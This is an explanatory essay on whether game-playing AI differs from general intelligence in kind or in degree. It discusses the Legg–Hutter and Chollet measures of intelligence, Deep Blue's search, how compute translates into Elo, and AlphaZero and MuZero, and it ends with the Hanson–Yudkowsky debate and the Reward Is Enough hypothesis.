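# Is the gap between game-playing AI and general intelligence one of kind or of degree?

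## The question and what would count as an answer

The best chess programs now beat every human player, but they can do nothing else. A person who plays chess badly can usually drive a car, argue about politics and pick up an unfamiliar card game in an evening. Researchers call such programs narrow AI, meaning systems competent at one task or a fixed set of tasks. They use general intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), for the ability to handle or learn the range of tasks that humans can. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrated the difference with Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, they wrote, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had substantially reworked it.

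Almost nobody disputes that contrast. The dispute is over what it would take to get from the engine to the person.

### Two views and a complication

The gap is one of degree if existing methods could close it with more compute (the arithmetic a system performs), larger models and more varied training data. It is one of kind if closing it requires a component that those methods lack.

The two views imply different results on tasks unlike those a system was trained on. If the gap is one of degree, performance on these unfamiliar tasks should rise as builders scale the same method by enlarging the model, the data or the compute. If the gap is one of kind, performance on them should stall until builders add a new component, though performance on the trained tasks may keep climbing. Chess strength cannot decide between the views, because both imply that a bigger chess engine will play better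 chess.

Testing the prediction requires a rule for what counts as "the same method". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and only a few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If every small change counted as a new component, no result could refute the second view. A sensible rule is to count a method as new only when its paradigm changes, meaning what the system learns from, how it learns, or its architecture, and to count the small changes as part of scaling.

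A third possibility blurs the distinction, because making a system much bigger may give it new kinds of ability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, lists abilities that language models apparently gained as a by-product of being made bigger, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Many researchers extrapolated from this that the remaining gap is "quantitative, not qualitative", a view close to the scaling hypothesis. By the definitions above, such a jump is still a difference of degree, because nobody changed the method. But someone who had seen only the small systems would have had good reason to call it a difference of kind, so a stall at one size is weak evidence about what will happen at the next.

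Kriuk himself rejects the extrapolation. He argues that scale produces "broader narrow intelligence", meaning that the system covers more tasks, but people still have to adapt it to new ones and its structure stays fixed whatever the problem. A transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. His point about the need for people is fair and can be checked. His point about structure is less persuasive, since a human brain does not turn into a decision tree either, and Kriuk would need to show that generality requires such a change.

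### How the systems work

Tree search chooses a move by looking ahead. The program plays out possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and works back to the move with the best outcome. Plaat's textbook on games and machine learning, *Learning to Play* (2020), traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue also used it. The classic version, minimax, examines every move on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples only some continuations and worked much better than minimax in Go.

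A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a move. Training automatically sets the network's many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest case, it compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, slightly adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

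In reinforcement learning, a system learns without being shown correct answers. It tries actions, receives a reward signal, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought reward. In a two-player game, it can generate its own practice games by playing against itself (self-play). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined reinforcement learning and neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

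An Elo rating measures a player's strength relative to other players of the same game, and gives no information about any other game. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player with a lead of *D* points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91.

### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

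Elo is therefore unsuitable for comparing an engine with a person who can also drive. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover any agent at any task. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they borrowed the set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a reward. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent learns this after a while and changes its guess.

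Their measure adds up an agent's reward over every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule, possibly with chance in it, that takes the history so far and gives the next action.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
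- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count most.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting formalises Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

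Every agent has a score on this scale, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that achieves the maximum. Deep Blue scores very low. It gets a high reward in chess, but chess is a complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which actions brought reward after each observation, takes the best recorded action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

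A chess engine and a generalist could still differ in kind even though they lie on the same continuous scale. The reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so even perfect chess adds no more than $2^{-K(\text{chess})}$ to the total. Deep Blue with a thousand times the compute would score close to that limit on chess and remain near the bottom of the scale. A continuous measure has intermediate values, but a given method may not be able to reach them. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, argue that the measure rises smoothly with compute given ideal algorithms, but that real systems may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

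The measure is also difficult to apply. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a working test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. This objection matters here because driving and arguing are complicated environments, so they get almost no weight. Legg and Hutter also admitted that they did not know how a human would score and that some machine-learning algorithms might compare well, which makes the measure awkward for comparing engines with people.

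### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring performance at all. He defined the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much it practised, and how far the tasks went beyond the practice. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

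Priors are the relevant information built into the system before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it picks up during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from both the starting system and the simplest perfect solution to the training situations. Chollet states all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task, then averages over tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it.

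On this definition, skill at a single task shows very little about intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer that they used a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a machine because its builders can program the knowledge in, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or train it on large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that pairs situations with suitable actions and responds to each new situation with the action stored for the nearest one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalizing at all. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It handled 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

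This is also Chollet's reply to the field's old complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds ("that's not thinking"). He argues that the intelligence in a chess program belonged to the researchers who wrote it. Even if that is true of Deep Blue, it is unclear how far the argument extends to a system that worked out most of its own play.

Chollet, too, treats general intelligence as a spectrum. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, broad generalization the ability to handle a whole field of activity such as driving, and extreme generalization the ability to handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything seen before. He argued that more data on a task can raise a system's skill without making it generalize more broadly, and that the deep learning systems of 2019 were stuck at local generalization.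 He granted that later methods derived from deep learning might go further. His evidence predates today's large language models, so his conclusion about deep learning needs to be checked against them.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about using a single absolute scale. Human intelligence is specialised. People find short routes through a handful of points almost optimally, but do badly when asked to find the longest route. He therefore measures machines against the range of tasks that matter to humans. He also built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to apply his definition. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a benchmark measures only aptitude at one class of puzzle. This worry is more about the test than the definition, but people use the test in practice because Chollet's formula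 also depends on quantities that nobody can compute exactly.

### Two agents, two rankings

An invented example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose the world contains four games whose shortest descriptions take 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. Their Legg–Hutter weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/256.

A stocked agent starts with its programmers' strategies for the first three of four games. It earns a reward of 0.9 in each of those and 0 in the fourth, for which it has no strategy. A learning agent starts out knowing little and loses the early rounds of every game while it works out what earns reward. It eventually plays as well as the stocked agent, and it earns 0.6 in each of the four games.

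For Chollet's ratio, suppose the stocked agent starts with 95% of each solution and has to work out the last 5%. The learning agent starts with 10%, gets 40% from practice and has to work out the remaining 50%. Chollet compares systems only on tasks both can learn, which excludes the fourth game. Both agents reach the same final skill in the other three, so the skill term cancels.

| | Stocked agent | Learning agent |
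|---|---|---|
| Reward, first three games | 0.9 each | 0.6 each |
| Reward, fourth game | 0 | 0.6 |
| Legg–Hutter score | 0.394 | 0.265 |
| Priors + experience | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Chollet's ratio | about 0.05 | 1 |

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks the stocked agent first because it counts reward regardless of where the competence came from. Chollet's ranks the learning agent first, by a factor of 19, because it counts everything the programmers supplied against an agent. Deep Blue scores poorly on both, since its stock covers a single game. The two measures diverge for systems with an enormous and varied stock, such as a language model trained on much of the internet.

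The same disagreement appears in the current argument about AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that predicting the next word is as specific a training task as chess, but it forces a system to learn so much about the world that its uses become open-ended. The AI researcher Joscha Bach replied that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, which is in effect an appeal to the denominator in Chollet's measure.

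We also have to decide whether the question is about the learning system or what it produces. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than the finished model. Chollet likewise distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. A training method may therefore be fairly general even when each program it produces plays only one game.

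### Three questions for every system

Since neither formula gives a usable number for a real system, the evidence has to come from plainer facts. Three questions apply to every case from Deep Blue onwards:

1. What did added compute buy?
2. What did people have to supply for each new task?
3. What carried over to tasks the system was not trained for?

Compute may improve a system at its trained task or make it competent at other tasks, and only the second effect bears on the dispute. People's contributions include hand-written rules, example games, reward signals and the harness, which is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Kriuk adds the choice of prompts and fine-tuning settings. These are easy to overlook, and a system that seems to adapt by itself may depend on them a good deal.

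Carry-over, or transfer, is the hardest of the three to establish. Chollet separates tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers. An unseen level of a familiar video game is new only to the system, because the developers could prepare for levels of that kind.

If transfer grows with compute while each new task needs less human work, the evidence favours a difference of degree. If more compute improves performance only on the trained task, and engineers must do more work for every new task, it favours a difference of kind, at least at the sizes anyone has tried. If transfer appears abruptly beyond a certain size, with no change in method, that would be an example of the third possibility.

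Forecasters care about the answer because if the difference is one of degree, they can use trends in compute to estimate when general intelligence will arrive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the product of gains in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. If the difference is one of kind, the date depends on an invention that those trends can't predict. They also allow that progress under the current paradigm may run into its limits by the end of the decade.

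## Deep Blue and chess by search

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games in New York, having lost to him the year before. By then researchers had been using chess as a test of machine intelligence for almost fifty years.

Shannon (1950) explained the choice of chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The rules and the goal of chess are sharply defined, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. People also generally believed that good play requires thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either accept that machines could think or narrow what they meant by thinking. Shannon conceded that a chess machine might have no practical use, but he hoped it would help in solving other problems, such as translation, logical deduction and routing telephone calls. He thought machines for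 these were possible in the immediate future.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created an early chess program, wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, describes how programs improved gradually over about four decades, beating beginners first and then increasingly strong players.

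John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", often repeated the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and what they learn about inheritance holds for other animals. Chess was supposed to be useful to AI in the same way. In *AI as Sport*, published in *Science* in 1997, a month after the match, McCarthy complained that the field had forgotten this purpose. He compared it to geneticists spending decades breeding flies for racing, which would produce very fast flies but only a little science.

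### How Deep Blue chose a move

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, the opening position leads to some 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop after a certain number of half-moves, or plies (single moves by one player), and estimate how good each resulting position is.

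A chess program estimates how good a position is with a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Some of these numbers were common chess wisdom and others were his own rough guesses.

He illustrated minimax with a position in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always picks the reply that is worst for White, White's moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

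Alpha–beta search, which several researchers invented independently, reaches the same decision with less work. Suppose the program has already scored White's first move at +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7. That is worse than +1, so the program can skip the other two replies. The saving is greatest when the program examines the best moves first.

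Deep Blue ran this kind of search on an IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed the machine, credit its victory to factors including the chips, the division of the search among many processors, a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games, and search extensions, which follow critical lines further than the rest.

According to the 2002 version of the Deep Blue team's paper, each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and the whole machine typically searched 100 to 200 million. With about three minutes per move, it reached a uniform depth of about 12 half-moves, not counting the extensions.

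The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 machine. The team set most of the weights by hand and added some features to fix weaknesses seen in the 1996 games against Kasparov. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. A database of 700,000 games guided the machine when play left the book, and endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces.

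### What more compute bought

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average (Shannon put the number at 30 and McCarthy at 40). Without pruning, looking *d* half-moves ahead means examining about 35^*d* positions. If alpha–beta search always examines the best move first, the number falls to roughly

$$2 \times 35^{d/2}$$

At 200 million positions per second, a search of 12 half-moves would take more than 500 years without pruning and about 18 seconds with ideal pruning. Deep Blue needed minutes because its move ordering was imperfect and its search extensions took extra time.

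Even with ideal pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by √35, or about 5.9. Doubling the compute therefore deepens the search by log 2 / log 5.9, or about 0.39 of a half-move, and ten times the compute deepens it by about 1.3. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster. By this arithmetic, the faster machine would search just under four half-moves deeper.

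Four extra half-moves make a chess program much stronger, though the number sounds small. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports an experimental finding that each extra half-move adds about 200 Elo points on average. Doubling the compute should then add about 78 points, and Hsu's thousandfold speed-up should add nearly 800.

Estimates from actual programs are similar. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points. They also quote the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed. For Stockfish, a leading modern engine, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula in which a lead of Δ*E* points is equivalent to running faster by a factor of exp(Δ*E*/143).

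| Source of the estimate | Basis | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic above | 0.39 of a half-move at 200 points each | 78 |
| Deep Blue team | Planning figure for the match hardware | 60 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Correlation across programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Grace | Chess algorithms in general | 30–60 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Speed-ups of Stockfish | 99 |

The estimates come from different programs and opponents, so some spread is expected. Thompson and colleagues' figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programs that ran on faster machines were usually newer and better written too. But in every estimate, each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant number of points, so each further gain of the same size takes twice as much compute as the one before.

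Grace compares these figures with a very rough estimate that people gain about 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size. If that were right, brains would be using a method that scales far better than tree search. She warns that the correlations behind the estimate are problematic, and one of its inputs is another writer's unsupported guess, so it is weak evidence.

Better software can also replace a lot of hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke found that a modern version of Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994. He estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, which would be worth 400 Elo points by the Deep Blue team's rule. Kasparov has said that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

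McCarthy wrote in 1997 that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation, and he wanted tournaments to restrict it so that programmers would have to work out how people think about chess. People consider only a few promising moves, for instance, whereas programs since about 1969 had mostly examined every move. Modern engines do concentrate on the likelier lines, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* explains. Yet Stockfish on a 486 uses far less computation than Deep Blue did and still plays only chess, which counts against blaming Deep Blue's narrowness on brute force.

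### Why the gains stayed inside chess

Compute affected only how many positions Deep Blue could examine. People supplied everything else. They programmed in the rules, which let the machine predict exactly what position would follow any move. They also defined the goal and wrote the evaluation function that scored positions before the end of the game. A deeper search finds a better route to a high score, but it can't change what earns a high score or produce rules for a different activity.

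To drive a car, Deep Blue would have needed a rule for predicting what the road would look like after each turn of the wheel, including what other drivers would do, and a formula for scoring the result. Nobody could write either, so adding a million more chips would not have helped.

Understanding AI makes a similar argument. Chess has simple, deterministic rules and no hidden information, so more computing power can always improve a chess program. In translation, invention or running an organisation, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. A reader of the article objected that chess programs depend on knowledge too, because nothing in the rules makes a rook worth five points. People learned that from experience and programmed it in. The objection is correct, but chess takes little enough knowledge that a small team could write down what the search needed.

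Legg and Hutter's point about changed rules holds even for a modest change. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He argued that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they divide a position into regions, analyse these mostly separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole. If the wider board offered four times as many moves, each extra half-move would multiply the compute needed by about 12 instead of 6, and a program that could search 12 half-moves ahead on the ordinary board would reach fewer than 9 with the same compute.

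Deep Blue's method was more adaptable than the machine itself. Plaat notes that programs for checkers and Othello also combined search with evaluation. A programmer who moved from chess to Othello could keep alpha–beta search and write new rules and a new evaluation function. This generality was limited because a person had to do new work for each game. Programs of this type also remained weak at Go, where a position can offer up to 361 moves.

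### The first-step fallacy and Moravec's paradox

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to describe programs like Deep Blue as steps towards general intelligence. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy. It assumes that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards human intelligence since its earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

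Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, put this first among the four fallacies in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as first steps. Like Dreyfus, she sees common sense as the recurring obstacle along the supposed continuum. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of how things and people behave that even small children have.

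The monkey comparison works because we know where the moon is and that no tree reaches it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about intelligence. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that a better chess program is not in itself evidence of progress towards generality, and the history of Deep Blue supports this. But it doesn't show that no continuum exists, or that every method that starts with narrow successes will stop there.

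Chess also gave people the wrong idea about which tasks are hard. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people inherit these abilities so well developed that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it impressive because they are still bad at it. Deep Blue fitted the pattern. It could beat Kasparov, but a member of the IBM team had to sit at the board and move its pieces.

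Moravec's paradox undermines Shannon's assumption that a task which requires thought in people must also require it in machines, but it doesn't show that the gap is one of kind. Moravec believed that perception takes enormous computation and that machines would achieve it once their hardware approached the power of the brain, which would make the gap one of degree.

McCarthy disagreed. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He argued that when a program needs vast computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was Go. In 1997, he had said that dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary" for playing Go well, and that nobody knew how to make a computer do this effectively.

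AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years after McCarthy's 2007 article, without a hand-written routine for dividing up the board. Its neural networks may have learned something equivalent, but people did not first have to understand the missing mechanism and then program it in, as McCarthy had supposed they would. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. But the result doesn't show that more computing power alone is enough, because AlphaGo also learned how to evaluate positions, which counts as a change of paradigm.

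Deep Blue is therefore good evidence about search with a hand-built evaluation function, but poor evidence about methods that use compute differently. It used its extra compute to look further ahead, relying on knowledge that people had supplied. A learning system can also use compute to acquire knowledge, as DeepMind's AlphaZero later did in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

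## AlphaZero and MuZero as one learning method for many games

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, began by imitating human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play alone. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version of the same program. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it learned to play each one well by playing against itself.

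### How AlphaZero learns

In place of Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation function, AlphaZero has a neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, together with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. They improve through a loop:

1. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
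2. The program picks a move at random, favouring the moves that the search visited most often. It chooses moves for both sides in this way.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's value comes closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts. The program then plays more games with the new weights.

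Within a simulation, the program needs a rule for deciding which move to follow next. Silver and colleagues describe it in words: favour moves with few visits so far, a high probability and a high average value. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula, with the constants that AlphaZero used for board games. The program follows the move *a* with the highest score:

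$$Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{N + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

- $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions reached through move $a$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move.
- $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $N$ is the total for all moves in the position.
- $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$ are constants. For small searches the bracket stays close to 1.25.

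Suppose, for example, that a position has three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits. The bracket is then about 1.255.

| Move | Probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 68 | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.691 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.20 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.314 | 0.714 |

The program follows C, even though C has the lowest average, because it has hardly examined that move. If the new position is worth only 0.20, C's average drops to 0.375 and its score to about 0.655, so the next simulation follows B. The search therefore runs most of its simulations on promising moves and occasionally checks doubtful ones.

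The training step reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the value the network predicted, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is each move's share of the search visits, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's move probabilities. The last term discourages large weights $\theta$. If the search stopped at the 100 visits in the table, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ would be (0.68, 0.25, 0.07) and $\mathbf{p}$ would be (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The middle term would then be 0.885, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.795 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly. If the network had predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would add 0.64.

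AlphaZero's training loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose without search. The network learns to reproduce the search's results, so the next search starts from a better network. Unlike Deep Blue's search, AlphaZero's also generates the data that improves its evaluation.

### Results and their cost

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and almost all the same settings, for the three games. Each training run used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network's weights.

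| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 40,000 | not reported |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million | not reported |

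AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but the full nine-hour run used 5,000 chips, equivalent to about five years on a single chip. Once trained, it examined roughly one position for every 900 that Stockfish did, and its strength rose faster than Stockfish's with extra thinking time.

Chess programmers reasonably objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind responded in *Science* in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under more usual conditions. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

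### A general method and narrow players

AlphaZero's developers had to supply much less for each new game than Deep Blue's team did for chess. They programmed in the rules and a way of encoding positions and moves, adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and set a maximum game length. They did not have to write an evaluation function or an opening book, or work out what makes a shogi position good.

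But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network takes in 362 grids of 9 by 9 squares and gives probabilities for 11,259 possible moves. The chess network could not accept a shogi position as input, and the shogi network began from random weights, so no chess skill could carry over.

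The method was therefore general across these games, but every player it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue. Plaat describes the development from hand-written heuristics to self-play as progress towards "somewhat more general intelligence". That is fair for the learning algorithm but wrong for any program it trained.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search constantly uses the rules to determine which moves are legal, what position follows each one and whether the game is over. AlphaZero therefore works only for activities that someone can simulate exactly. Deep Blue would have had the same problem with driving, which nobody can simulate exactly.

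Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the obstacle by having the program learn its own world model, which predicts what an action will lead to. MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as a board or 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

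A hidden state in MuZero only has to yield correct predictions of the reward, the value and the move that the search would choose. It doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen, so MuZero can ignore scenery that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero did not work entirely "without the rules." It received the list of legal moves in the current position, and it practised in a program that enforced the rules and reported the winner, but it could not consult the rules when looking ahead. Even so, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

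The team also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, a standard set on which earlier planning programs had done badly. Researchers score these games so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%, though a few very high scores, such as about 28,500% on *Time Pilot*, inflate the mean. MuZero did worse than the human tester on six games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored zero. A player of that game has to complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points, so a system that learns from reward has nothing to learn from until it earns some by chance.

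Extra compute also helped MuZero less on Atari than in Go. In Go, it kept improving when it searched for up to a hundred times longer than in training, but on Atari the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its learned model of the Atari games was less accurate. If so, errors in the model limit how much a longer search can help, a problem that programs with the exact rules did not have.

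Here too, each game had its own network, trained for 12 hours on 40 chips. The average over 57 games therefore combines the results of 57 specialist networks. The network that excelled at *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, had no training on *Pong*.

### What people concluded

AlphaGo Zero had already revived an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI system might improve very suddenly thanks to a few deep insights, while Hanson expected AI to advance gradually as many groups accumulated tools and knowledge. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side because it had a simple design and became stronger by discarding everything people had learned about Go over the centuries.

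Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science had long produced simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, with superhuman performance at particular jobs. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one that general intelligence would need, or close to the last.

AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi showed that the method worked beyond Go, and MuZero extended it to video games. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a powerful learning method can be simple. But Hanson asked how many different tools a general intelligence requires, and success at any number of games can't answer that if every game has a clear score and allows unlimited practice.

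Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went much further in *Reward Is Enough*, proposing that the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can all arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. AlphaZero was one of their examples. Its only reward was for the game's result, yet it learned about openings, tactics and endgames because winning required them. Similarly, a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would have to learn to recognise dishes, handle them and perhaps persuade people to make less mess. Silver later built a research programme on this idea.

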